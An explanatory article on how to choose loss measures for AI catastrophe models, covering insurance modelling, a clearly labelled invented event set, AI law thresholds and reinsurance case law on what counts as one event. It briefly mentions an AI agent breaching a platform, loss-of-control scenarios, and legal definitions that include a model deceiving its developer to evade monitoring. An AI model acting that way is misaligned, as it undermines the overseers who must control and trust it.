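# How to choose loss measures for an AI catastrophe model

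## What a catastrophe model reports

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation of rare disasters. It assigns a frequency and a loss to each event in a long list of possible events, then estimates how often losses of each size will occur. Insurers use these models to set premiums, to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, and to check that they would survive a very bad year. The early models covered hurricanes and earthquakes. Modellers have since added floods, wildfires, terrorism and cyberattacks.

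Catastrophe models exist because claims records are a poor guide to rare events. NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), a consultation draft from the association of US state insurance regulators, describes what happened when Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992. After landfall, modellers projected that insured losses could reach $13 billion, but insurers who relied on their own claims history did not believe it. Insured losses eventually reached $15.5 billion, and several insurers became insolvent.

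This difficulty is worse for advanced AI, because the disasters people fear most from it have no claims history. AI modellers also have to decide what to count, a question hurricane modellers can mostly ignore. The loss measure is the quantity used to measure how bad an event is. Insurers use insured dollars almost by default. But an AI catastrophe could also destroy uninsured output, kill people, or leave AI systems running outside human direction, and a model that reports only insured dollars would show very little of this.

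Most catastrophe models have four modules. The hazard module holds the event set, a list of simulated events, each with a yearly frequency and (for a hurricane) a track and a map of wind speeds. The exposure module lists the buildings at risk, with their addresses, construction and insured values. The vulnerability module converts an event's intensity into damage, for example by giving the share of a wooden house's value that a gust of a certain speed destroys. The financial module applies deductibles and limits to that damage to calculate what an insurer pays. *NatPar* (2026), a paper on natural-catastrophe modelling, explains that models are split this way so that modellers can update and validate each module separately, with its own data.

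The structure carries over to AI fairly easily. For a defective update to a widely used AI model, the hazard is the update and how often such updates happen. The exposure is the set of companies that rely on the model, and what they rely on it for. Vulnerability is the revenue each company loses per day of bad output, and the financial module is the set of insurance policies that might pay. Changing the loss measure changes what the model needs. To report deaths, the modeller needs people in the exposure data and a function that estimates deaths from the event, but doesn't need deductibles. Some insurance models already estimate harm to people as an intermediate step. According to NAIC, terrorism models estimate the number and severity of injuries in each building, then convert them into workers' compensation payouts.

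### What exists for AI in late 2026

Two documents from 2026 come closest to a starting point, both from firms that sell to the market they describe. CyberCube sells cyber-risk analytics to insurers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies and insures AI agents (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Each firm stands to gain if insurers decide that AI needs its own models and policies.

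CyberCube's *Machine State of Mind* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum) sorts AI-driven losses into six event families and gives real incidents for each.

| Event family | What goes wrong | An incident listed under it |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a model is built creates legal liability | Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement with authors over training data |
| Output generation failure | The AI gives a person bad information, and the person acts on it | Deloitte Australia's partial refund for a report with fabricated citations |
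| Automated decision failure | The AI itself takes a harmful decision | An OpenAI agent's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision does physical harm, by accident or malice | A $243m verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | AI gives attackers new ways to exploit people and machines | A deepfake fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6m |
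| Supply chain and dependency failure | Part of the AI technology stack fails or becomes unavailable | The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model three days after its release |

The paper's subtitle describes a framework for "quantifying" AI-driven risk, but the paper contains no frequencies, modelled losses or curve. Its grid sets the six families against eleven types of insurance policy, with every square left blank for each insurer to fill in according to its own wordings. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, interprets the blanks as deliberate, since the answer differs from insurer to insurer. That seems fair for coverage, but not for frequency and severity. How often a foundation model (one of the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products) fails badly does not depend on any insurer's wording, and someone has to estimate it before the families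 can become an event set.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is a long policy report led by AIUC, with more than thirty authors, including people at insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. AIUC employs the lead author, which the report discloses as a conflict of interest where it discusses AIUC's own standard for AI agents. The report's main concern is accumulation, the chance that one cause triggers claims on thousands of policies at once. It cites a figure that three providers account for over 80% of foundation-model deployments, so a flaw at one of them could spread quickly, though it also notes that most application developers reduce this risk by keeping a backup with a different provider. Insurers currently exclude such failures or cap policies at tens of millions of dollars.

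The report instead calls for a set of quantified AI catastrophe scenarios. Each would include a definition of the event, an estimate of the probable maximum loss, and the loss to expect once in 100 or once in 250 years. Trout and colleagues recommend that modelling firms such as Moody's and Verisk begin this work, and say much of the infrastructure does not exist yet.

A catastrophe model's standard output is an exceedance curve, which shows how often losses reach each size. No published model with such a curve for AI had turned up by early October 2026, though a vendor or reinsurer may well hold one in private. The obstacle to a credible model is a lack of data for several modules, including hazard and exposure. On hazard, *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) concludes that there is no loss history of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how strongly losses move together in the extremes,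 and that modellers can only borrow from analogues such as cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents. The Lloyd's Market Association lacked market data on claims or underwriting, so in mid-2025 it asked its members for their opinions. Exposure is also hard to measure. Laux and colleagues observe that a scan from outside can establish that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but cannot easily show what the company uses it for.

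*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a more basic problem than missing frequencies, which is that nobody can assign a probability to an event nobody has imagined, and some AI disasters are of this kind. It proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of underwriters assign probabilities and losses to them, repeating the process to identify more of these events. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They say that by the 1970s insurers rated the risk of nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy on very little loss data, thanks in part to resident engineers and inspections. That precedent is encouraging only up to a point, because a reactor changes slowly between inspections, while Trout and colleagues also report that the length of task an AI agent can complete is doubling about every four months.

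### Six invented events

Nobody has published a filled-in event set, so the example used from here on is made up, and its numbers are not estimates. They are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and chosen so that different loss measures give different answers.

| Event | Yearly frequency | Economic loss | Insured loss | Deaths | Control level (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Defective model update | 0.10 | $20bn | $3bn | 0 | 0 |
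| B. AI-enabled malware | 0.02 | $500bn | $40bn | 2,000 | 1 |
| C. AI-assisted pathogen release | 0.002 | $5,000bn | $100bn | 5 million | 0 |
| D. Slow harm from faulty decision systems | 0.05 | $10bn | $2bn | 10,000 | 1 |
| E. Reversible loss of control over infrastructure | 0.001 | $1,000bn | $20bn | 1,000 | 4 |
| F. Human extinction | 0.0001 | no meaningful figure | no meaningful figure | 8.2 billion | 5 |

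A frequency of 0.10 means one event every ten years on average. Insured loss is the part of the economic loss that insurance pays. The control level is a rank for how far people have lost control of AI systems, where 0 is no loss and 5 is permanent and total loss.

The first five events fit CyberCube's families reasonably well. Event A, a flawed model version, is a supply-chain failure, and B is adversarial exploitation. C belongs under physical perils, where CyberCube lists harmful biological agents. D fits partly in the family for bad output and partly in the one for bad decisions. E would probably go under physical perils too, as misdirected critical infrastructure. F fits none of the families, which is unsurprising in a classification written for insurers.

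### From the event set to the curve

An exceedance curve gives, for each size of loss, the yearly probability or rate at which losses reach or exceed it. Each point on the curve is the sum of the frequencies of all events that reach a given threshold. For an insured loss of at least $20 billion, those events are B, C and E, with frequencies of 0.02, 0.002 and 0.001. The total is 0.023 a year, or about once in 43 years. Repeating this at every insured loss in the table gives the whole curve.

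| Insured loss of at least | Events that reach it | Yearly rate | Yearly probability | One divided by the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | A, B, C, D, E | 0.173 | 15.9% | 5.8 years |
| $3bn | A, B, C, E | 0.123 | 11.6% | 8.1 years |
| $20bn | B, C, E | 0.023 | 2.3% | 43 years |
| $40bn | B, C | 0.022 | 2.2% | 45 years |
| $100bn | C | 0.002 | 0.2% | 500 years |

The rate and the probability differ slightly because a year can hold more than one event. If events arrive independently at a steady average rate λ (a Poisson process), the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ). For λ = 0.023 that is 2.27%. Strictly, the return period is one divided by this probability, which gives 44 years rather than the 43 you get from dividing by the rate. The difference hardly matters at low rates, but it begins to matter at the top of the table, where the return period is 5.8 years using the rate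 and 6.3 using the probability.

A 100-year loss has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. People often misread the return period as a schedule, but NAIC explains that such a loss can occur in two consecutive years or not occur for centuries.

This toy curve moves in steps because it has only five events, each with a single loss. A working model has thousands of events and gives each a spread of possible losses around its average. The spread can greatly change the rate of very large losses. Suppose B's average cost to insurers stays at $40 billion, but one in ten occurrences of B costs $100 billion or more. That adds 0.002 to the rate at $100 billion, doubling it, so the 500-year loss becomes a 250-year loss.

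The average annual loss summarizes the curve in one number, the sum of each event's frequency multiplied by its loss. The economic figures (in billions of dollars) are 2 for A, 10 for B, 10 for C, 0.5 for D and 1 for E, for a total of $23.5 billion a year. The insured figures are 0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02, for a total of $1.42 billion a year. Both totals exclude F because it has no dollar figure to multiply, and readers should be told this.

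Simulation gives the same average annual loss. A 10,000-year run of the model should produce about 1,000 As, 200 Bs, 20 Cs, 500 Ds and 10 Es. With those counts, insured losses total $14,200 billion, or an average of $1.42 billion a year. Few individual years come close to that average, and about 84% of the simulated years contain no event. Annual losses in real models are also skewed, but less so. Verisk (2026), in *Europe's Insured Losses Are Climbing as Catastrophes, Inflation and Construction Costs Combine*, puts the average annual insured loss from natural catastrophes worldwide at $171 billion, with $477 billion at the 100-year return period and $606 billion at 250 years. Verisk says that most years fall below the average and extreme years far exceed it.

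The average also doesn't distinguish frequent events from enormous ones. B and C each contribute $10 billion a year to the economic total, but one is a $500 billion event every 50 years and the other is a $5 trillion event every 500 years. A government preparing for them would want to know which it was facing, and only the curve shows that.

The curve has two versions. If a year brings N events with losses Z₁ to Z_N, the occurrence curve tracks the largest of those losses, and the aggregate curve tracks their sum, X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N. This sum is the same compound Poisson model that Carpenter and colleagues use for AI losses. The sum can never be smaller than the largest loss, so the aggregate curve never lies below the occurrence curve.

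The gap between the occurrence and aggregate probabilities depends on how often moderate events fall in the same year. In the example, only B, C or E can cause an insured loss of at least $5 billion alone, so the occurrence probability at that threshold is 2.3%. But an A and a D in the same year also add up to $5 billion, and two As add up to $6 billion. Counting every such combination raises the probability to 3.2% and shortens the return period from 44 years to about 32. At $20 billion the gap nearly disappears, because it would take at least seven As and Ds in one year to reach that total without a bigger event. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2026) shows a similarly narrow gap in an illustration for a single company, with an occurrence loss of $200 million and an aggregate loss of $202 million at a return period of 100 years, and $500 million and $520 million at 250 years.

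All of these calculations also work with other columns of the event table, but the choice of column changes which events look serious. D has the lowest insured loss per event of the five events that have a dollar figure, so a modeller who deleted events with small insured losses would delete D first. Yet D kills five times as many people as B, while costing insurers a twentieth as much. Weighting by frequency widens the gap in deaths, to an average of 500 a year for D and 40 for B. It also changes which event ranks last by insured loss, from D to E, at $20 million a year, even though E is the worst event for human control short of extinction.

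## Starting from the decision the model serves

The two rankings of event E, by insured dollars and by control level, suit different decisions. A modeller should therefore find out who will use the output, and for what, before picking a loss measure. Most users are likely to be insurers, governments, regulators or AI developers.

### Four users and the losses they need

An insurer deciding how much capital to hold wants to know how much it might have to pay in a very bad year. The measure for that is its total net loss for the year, meaning what it still owes after its reinsurers have paid. EU solvency rules set the standard at the 200-year loss, which has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a year. Suppose a single insurer covered the whole market in the example and bought no reinsurance. On the insured-loss curve, the yearly probability falls from 2.2% at $40 billion to 0.2% at $100 billion,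 so the insurer's 200-year loss from a single event is $40 billion, the insured loss from B. The same calculation on economic loss gives $500 billion. An insurer that used economic loss would hold twelve and a half times as much capital and would have to charge premiums that few customers would pay.

The insurer can ignore deaths that lead to no claim, and it can ignore extinction because no one would be left to pay or receive claims. But it can't ignore uninsured losses entirely. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew coverage. The insurer's investments would then fall in the same year that the claims arrived. The insurer also has to add up claims from different kinds of policy. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five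 ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across insurance lines.

A government backstop is a promise to pay some of the losses that insurers can't bear. Trout and colleagues suggest backstops, along with catastrophe bonds and a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, for risks such as infrastructure collapse and loss of control. A treasury needs the insured loss to estimate what its backstop would cost. It also needs the economic loss to judge whether the backstop is large enough, because uninsured companies and households will ask for help too. It can leave out events like A and D if insurers can absorb them, and it has little need to know which insurer pays what.

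Suppose the government agrees to pay insured losses above $50 billion. Event C would then cost it $50 billion, or 1% of the economic loss. Now suppose insurers write exclusions for AI that halve the insured loss from C. The government would pay nothing, but the pathogen would still do $5 trillion of damage. A treasury that looked only at insured losses would conclude that the problem had shrunk, even though more companies had lost their cover. Losing cover can itself do damage. Trout and colleagues cite the period after the September 11 attacks, when the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction and grounded aviation.

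A safety regulator decides how much risk a developer may impose on other people. It needs to know about deaths, serious injuries, and harms with no market price, such as loss of control, whether or not they are insured. Deductibles and reinsurance are irrelevant to that decision. If the regulator used the insurers' measure, insured loss per event, it would overlook the deaths from D.

The developer needs to know how much difference releasing its model would make. It can ignore risks that the release doesn't affect, such as a defective update from a competitor. Suppose the release would raise the frequency of C from 0.002 to 0.003 a year. That adds 5,000 expected deaths a year but only $100 million in expected insured losses, which a company with billions in revenue could treat as a cost of doing business. The developer's own legal liability would be an even worse guide, because a bankrupt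 company can't pay out more than it has.

### The measures legislators have chosen

California, New York and Illinois all define catastrophic AI harm in nearly the same words. The archived text of California's law, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
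- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

Either condition is enough, because they are joined by "or". The harm must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evades the control of its developer or user. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

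California's law is already in force. Two more take effect on January 1, 2027: New York's amended RAISE Act, whose definitions appear in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. These laws may not all survive. As of April, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considered the California and New York laws prime targets for a federal challenge (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

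Applying the shared definition to the invented events shows how much depends on the list of incidents.

| Event | Is the harm large enough? | Is it a single incident of a listed kind? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Defective model update | Yes, if lost revenue counts as property | No |
| B. AI-enabled malware | Yes | Only if the AI attacked without meaningful human oversight |
| C. AI-assisted pathogen release | Yes | Yes, if the AI gave expert-level help |
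| D. Slow harm from faulty decision systems | Yes | No |
| E. Reversible loss of control over infrastructure | Yes | Yes |
| F. Human extinction | Yes | Depends on the cause |

All the events meet the size thresholds if A's economic loss counts as property damage. Their combined rate is 0.1731 a year, or about once in six years. But if human criminals direct the malware in B, and F happens in one of the listed ways, only C, E and F meet the whole definition. Their combined rate is 0.0031 a year, or about once in 323 years. A modeller who included the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds but forgot the list of incidents would overstate the frequency by a factor of 56.

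The $1 billion threshold applies to "damage to, or loss of, property". All three laws count intangible property, so corrupted data might qualify, but it is less clear that sales lost during an outage would. The economic losses in the event table are therefore the wrong figures to compare with the threshold. A model built for these laws would need separate columns for property damage and serious injuries.

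The legislators behind SB 53 and RAISE probably did not base their thresholds on a value of life. Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million per death or serious injury, while the US Department of Transportation has recently valued a statistical life (what people pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death) at a little over $13 million. An earlier draft of SB 53, described in a California State Assembly analysis, set the bar at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion, and the original RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, used 100 or more people and at least $1 billion. The final laws halved the number of people and kept the billion. If the thresholds had reflected a value of life, that change would have doubled it.

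The thresholds also don't set an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. At $20 million a person, an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in property damage would count as a $1.7 billion loss, well over the dollar threshold. Under the laws, it falls short of both thresholds and isn't catastrophic. Above the threshold, the definition treats 51 deaths the same as 5 million. A modeller who wants to add deaths to dollars will need a conversion rate from another source.

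The same laws set a much lower threshold for reporting. A "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that injures one person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. An event set that contains only events with losses would miss some of the incidents that developers will report.

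The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. According to the law firm Freshfields, any one of four outcomes is enough: a death or serious harm to someone's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. Under draft European Commission guidance for high-risk AI systems, serious harm to health includes conditions that require hospitalisation (Taylor Wessing, 2025). This is a sensible trigger for a report, but a catastrophe model that used it as a threshold would include many accidents that each affected only one person.

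Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code to meet their duties under the Act. The code's safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives providers two days to report infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The drafters probably wanted early warning where damage could still spread. Using the deadlines as a severity scale would be a mistake, because a disrupted power grid is not necessarily worse than a death.

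The code also asks providers to assess "systemic risks", which go well beyond deaths and property. The broad categories are public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the examples include threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. Every provider must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they have a lot of freedom in how they do so. One company could comply by reporting "moderate" and another by reporting ranges for probability and for damage in euros, and nobody could add their answers together or reliably compare them.

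### Probability thresholds and capability thresholds

These laws describe bad outcomes, but a developer has to decide about a release before any outcome occurs. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued that developers should start by stating how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might be that a release must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. A capability threshold instead describes what a model would have to be able to do to count as too dangerous. Risk thresholds are more principled because they refer directly to the harm people care about. But Koessler and colleagues thought risk estimates were too unreliable to decide releases on their own, so they recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability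 thresholds.

Suppose that, for event C, one group every ten years makes a serious attempt to release a pathogen, and 2% of attempts succeed. That gives the frequency in the table, 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year. A developer decides that no model release may add more than 0.0001 to the yearly frequency of an event that kills over a million people. If the number of attempts stays the same, the success rate may rise to at most 2.1%. A model that raised it to 3% would add 0.001 a year, ten times the limit.

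But nobody could measure such a small change. Even if a trial were ethical, it would need about 315,000 people in each group to tell a success rate of 2.1% from one of 2% at the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power). A developer can test whether a model gives correct answers to difficult laboratory questions, but has to use judgement to estimate a frequency from those answers. Building a catastrophe model can at least make the developer write that judgement down as separate assumptions about attempts, success rates and deaths, which other people can dispute.

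Developers' frameworks in 2026 mostly rely on capability thresholds, and the law encourages this. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, providers must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities and include a safety margin, and they may add risk estimates. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework linked capabilities to harms. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, then set capability levels for the risks that could lead to such harm. One level was giving meaningful help to novices trying to create a known biological or chemical threat.

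For now, developers largely decide what risk is acceptable. Providers that sign the EU code agree to proceed only if they find the risk acceptable, but they write and justify the criteria themselves. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first such mandate in any state. The auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements for its framework and disclosures. The Illinois law does not set a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe for them to check against, and the other two state laws and the code don't set one either.

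### Five tests for a loss measure

A loss measure should cover the harm that matters to the user, and people should be able to observe it after an event so they can check the model against it. It should be hard to game, and it should make sense to add it up across events. It should also have an acceptance criterion, so the user can tell whether the modeled loss is too high. Here is how insured loss and deaths do on the six events.

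| Test | Insured loss | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the harm | Poorly: 8% of B's economic loss, 2% of C's | Well for C, D and F; misses A entirely and the lost control in E |
| Observable afterwards | Yes, from claims, though they can take years to settle | Usually for B and E; very hard for D |
| Can be summed | Yes for A to E; F has no figure | Yes for all six |
| Resists gaming | Poorly: new exclusions reduce it | Better, but people can dispute the cause of a death |
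| Has an acceptance criterion | Yes, for insurers' capital | Yes in some other industries, but not in these AI laws |

Some of these answers depend on who is using the model. An insurer wants to know only what it will pay, so it doesn't matter to the insurer if insured loss captures the harm poorly. That same gap makes insured loss unsuitable as a regulator's main measure, however reliable the claims data are.

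Event D shows why a loss measure needs a separate test for whether the losses can be observed. If D happened in the United States within a single year, its 10,000 deaths would add about 0.3% to the roughly 3 million that occur there annually. The deaths would be spread across many hospitals and benefit offices, and most of the families would never learn that software had played a part. A regulator could still use deaths as its measure, but it would have to detect the extra ones statistically, and it couldn't treat an absence of reported deaths as evidence of safety.

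Deaths are harder to manipulate than insured losses because a company can't reduce them by rewriting an insurance policy, but it can still argue about how to group them into incidents. If an AI system evades control and causes 40 deaths at each of three power companies, the developer has an obvious reason to call this three incidents, because each would fall below the statutory threshold of more than 50 people. A single incident with 120 deaths would exceed it.

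## Deciding what counts as one event

Whether three power companies count as one incident or three also affects the occurrence curve, which is based on the largest single event in each year. Suppose the $3 billion insured loss from event A, the defective model update, falls on 1,000 companies at $3 million each. A modeller who treats the update as one event enters a $3 billion loss with a frequency of 0.10. If each company's loss is a separate event instead, the modeller enters 1,000 losses of $3 million, which leaves the average annual loss at $300 million but removes A from the large-loss part of the curve that people use.

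Reinsurers had to settle this question long ago because it determines what they pay. Under an excess-of-loss contract, the reinsurer pays the part of each "loss occurrence" that exceeds an agreed amount, called the retention. The contract therefore needs a rule for which claims the insurer can add together. Menzies (2024) describes the usual rule in *Landmark Commercial Court decision on COVID-19 BI loss aggregation*. The claims must share a unifying cause, which may be one event, one catastrophe or (less often) one originating cause. They must also fall within a period set by the "hours clause", commonly 72, 96 or 168 hours, with up to 504 hours for some perils. Some contracts also require the claims to fall within one territory, such as a country or city.

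Suppose a hurricane lasts 144 hours and costs an insurer $80 million, spread evenly over that time, and the retention is $50 million. With a 168-hour limit, the insurer has one loss of $80 million and recovers $30 million. With a 72-hour limit, it has two losses of $40 million and recovers nothing.

### The nursery closures

After Covid-19, the courts had to apply these rules to a slow disaster. The insurer Covéa covered British nurseries for lost business, even where their premises were undamaged. The government closed schools and nurseries from 20 March 2020, and the nurseries stayed shut until July. Covéa paid them about £69.3 million plus costs, according to CPB Law's *Unipolsai Assucurazioni S.p.A -v- Covéa Insurance Plc*. Covéa then claimed on its reinsurance with UnipolSai, which covered losses above £10 million for each loss occurrence. 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess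 of loss reinsurance* (2024) explains that the contract defined a loss occurrence as all the individual losses directly caused by "one catastrophe". The contract allowed each occurrence 72 to 504 hours for named perils and 168 hours for anything else. UnipolSai refused to pay, and lost in arbitration, in the Commercial Court and in the Court of Appeal, which ruled in September 2024.

UnipolSai first argued that Covid-19 was a state of affairs rather than a catastrophe, which it said had to be a sudden and violent event capable of causing physical damage. The argument had some support in the history of this standard wording. Menzies recounts that the drafters replaced "event" with "catastrophe" after reinsurers were exposed to losses from long winter freezes, because they wanted to cover only happenings that were short, sharp and devastating. But the Commercial Court judge, Mr Justice Foxton,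 found this history of little help, because it predated insurance for closures without damage and the drafters had not written any such limit into the contract.

The Court of Appeal agreed with him. The contract allowed a flood to last three weeks, and riots can also build slowly, so suddenness couldn't be essential. Estates Gazette's *UnipolSai Assicurazioni SpA v Covéa Insurance plc* reports that the court accepted the outbreak in the weeks before 20 March as a coherent and discrete happening that was catastrophic regardless of the size of the losses. In any case, the arbitrators had found the exponential rise in infections that March sudden enough.

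Foxton declined to define a catastrophe for all purposes, but he gave guidance that a modeller can use. As HFW's *Reinsurance “catastrophes” and “hours clauses”* summarizes it, a catastrophe must be an identifiable happening with a rough beginning and end, be able to cause the individual losses directly, and bring a significant change for the worse. Unrelated claims don't become a catastrophe even if their total ruins the insurer.

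UnipolSai's second argument was that the nurseries lost money day by day, so only losses from the first 168 hours (one week) of closure counted. If the £69.3 million had built up evenly over about 15 weeks, one week's losses would have been £4.6 million, less than half the retention, and UnipolSai would have owed nothing.

The court held instead that each nursery suffered one loss on the day it closed, which included everything that followed from the closure. Seeger explains in *Court of Appeal determines Covid-19 pandemic was a catastrophe under reinsurance contract* that the judges read "occur" in the hours clause as "first occur". Reinsurers already treated lost business after a fire as occurring at the time of the fire, and the judges saw no reason to treat a closure differently. Splitting the loss by week would also have been artificial, because a closed business's costs and savings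 don't arrive evenly. On this reading, £59.3 million of the claim lay above the retention.

In a similar dispute between Markel and General Reinsurance, a different tribunal had decided that losses occurred daily, and Foxton overturned that part of its decision. That tribunal had also identified the catastrophe as the government's closure order, while the other tribunal had chosen the outbreak. Experienced arbitrators looking at the same disaster disagreed about what the event was, and Foxton let both answers stand.

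The decision appears to be final, as CPB Law's *Reinsurance Round-Up* (September 2026) lists no further appeal. It also includes a newer Covid-19 case about grouping losses. The insurer WRBC had paid 174 claims for cancelled conferences, trade shows and sporting fixtures in England and six US states. Its reinsurance had a $1 million deductible for each event, which most of the claims fell below. The reinsurers argued that each cancelled conference was a separate event. In April 2026, Mr Justice Waksman decided that the event was the government measure that caused the cancellations, and he grouped most of the losses in each jurisdiction under that jurisdiction's first restriction on large gatherings. Later measures that only continued, relaxed or trivially changed a restriction didn't count as new events. WRBC recovered about $49.5 million before interest, according to 7KBW's *WRBC Corporate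 Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited*.

HFW's *High Court considers meaning of ‘event’ in contingency excess of loss reinsurance* notes that neither side argued that the pandemic itself was the event, and that an appeal had been filed by the end of June. Both cases depended on English law and particular contracts, so they don't bind a modeller, but they show how much money can depend on which link in a causal chain someone picks as the event.

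### What cyber insurers treat as one event

Cyber insurers face a version of this problem that is closer to AI's, because a software failure can spread across countries. If one failure reached customers in 40 countries within an hour, a contract that limits each occurrence to a single country would count it as 40 occurrences.

Until recently, many cyber reinsurers didn't have to decide what counts as one event. Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events*, an interview from about 2023 with the head of the insurer's cyber business, says that cyber reinsurance was still mostly quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed proportion of premiums and losses, however the claims are grouped. Chubb wanted reinsurers to cover single large events instead, as they do for hurricanes, and that requires defining an event.

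Chubb defines a systemic event as a cyber incident that affects multiple entities through a single act. Its example is attackers exploiting a flaw in file-transfer software that thousands of businesses use. Its policy separates four kinds of widespread event: exploits of severe known vulnerabilities, exploits of severe vulnerabilities that nobody had yet fixed (zero-days), attacks through the software supply chain, and everything else. The harm must reach parties that have no relationship with the insured company. Chubb does not cover war or infrastructure failures. It worked with modelling firms to match their scenarios to these definitions.

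This settles the cause and most of the spread, but not whether to include losses at companies that depended on a victim without being touched by the attack themselves. The interview quotes a US Government Accountability Office report that describes systemic incidents as spilling over to such companies, with estimated losses of $2.8 billion to $1 trillion for a single event.

A modeller also has to decide when an event starts and how long it lasts, and hurricanes are a poor guide for this. Chubb compares a cyber catastrophe to a pandemic, with no geographic boundaries or time limits. A cyber event could start when the vulnerable software is released, when an attacker first uses the flaw, or when somebody notices. It could end when the developer publishes a fix or when the last customer installs it, which can be months later.

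### Where AI makes this harder

Suppose a coding assistant starts writing a subtle security hole into its customers' software in January. The developer discovers the problem in September, and attackers start using the hole in October. Under the Covéa reading, each loss dates from when the customer was first hit, which could mean January or October. January is defensible if the hole costs money to remove even when no attacker has used it. A modeller who wants to count only break-ins should choose October.

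In one insurance dispute, water had got into a 16,000-square-metre timber roof during its construction for the broadcaster Sky. Stewarts' *Insurers seek permission from Supreme Court* describes how the insurers contested their liability for damage after the policy had expired. The Court of Appeal treated the cause of the damage, rather than each damaged part, as the event. It also decided that Sky could recover the cost of dealing with foreseeable deterioration. The UK Supreme Court (2025) refused the insurers permission to appeal. By analogy, the coding assistant's flaw would be one event, however many holes it created.

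Customers can prolong the harm by failing to install a fix. Chubb's policy gives unpatched software full cover for 45 days, then gradually shifts the risk to the customer. A modeller could use a similar cut-off to separate losses caused by the original flaw from those caused by neglect, although 45 days would be an arbitrary choice for an AI model.

Events are also hard to define when one AI model causes many unrelated harms. The same model might give a hospital the wrong drug dose, misprice a bank's loans and invent a clause in a contract, each for a different reason. Three providers are behind most deployments, so a rule that grouped losses by provider would put most of the world's AI losses into three events. Under Foxton's guidance, these harms would likely count as separate events because they have no identifiable happening in common. A sensible rule would group harms only if correcting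 one defect would have prevented all of them.

Interacting AI agents may cause losses without having any defect to correct. Suppose electricity retailers let AI agents buy power for them, and over two days the agents react to each other's bids until prices rise a hundredfold and several retailers fail. Each agent did what its owner wanted. Under Chubb's single-act definition, there may be no systemic event. Under Foxton's guidance, the price spike would probably count as one, because it had a beginning and an end and caused the losses directly. Waksman also left open the possibility that several measures could together form a single event, though he rejected that argument on WRBC's facts. Trout and colleagues want their proposed catastrophe scenarios to include failures that emerge from many agents, and they suggest that insurers consider specifying in their contracts what unites a group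 of losses. Without that wording, the insurer and its reinsurer could disagree about whether the two days of bidding were one event.

### Event D and the 168-hour window

D is the slow harm from faulty decision systems. Suppose its $10 billion economic loss arises over two years, or 730 days. A 168-hour window covers 7 days, so if the systems harm new victims at an even rate, 7/730 of the total, or about $96 million, falls within the window. But if a single update harms every victim in the first week and they keep losing money for two years, all $10 billion counts under the Covéa reading.

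| Pattern of harm | Loss counted when the victim is first hit | Loss counted day by day |
|---|---|---|
| New victims hit evenly, each losing money at once | $96m | $96m |
| Everyone hit in the first week, with losses spread evenly over two years | $10bn | $96m |

The total damage is the same in every case, but under the Covéa reading, whether it counts as one event depends on how quickly the fault reaches people. A modeller therefore needs to know whether a faulty system spreads in one update or customer by customer.

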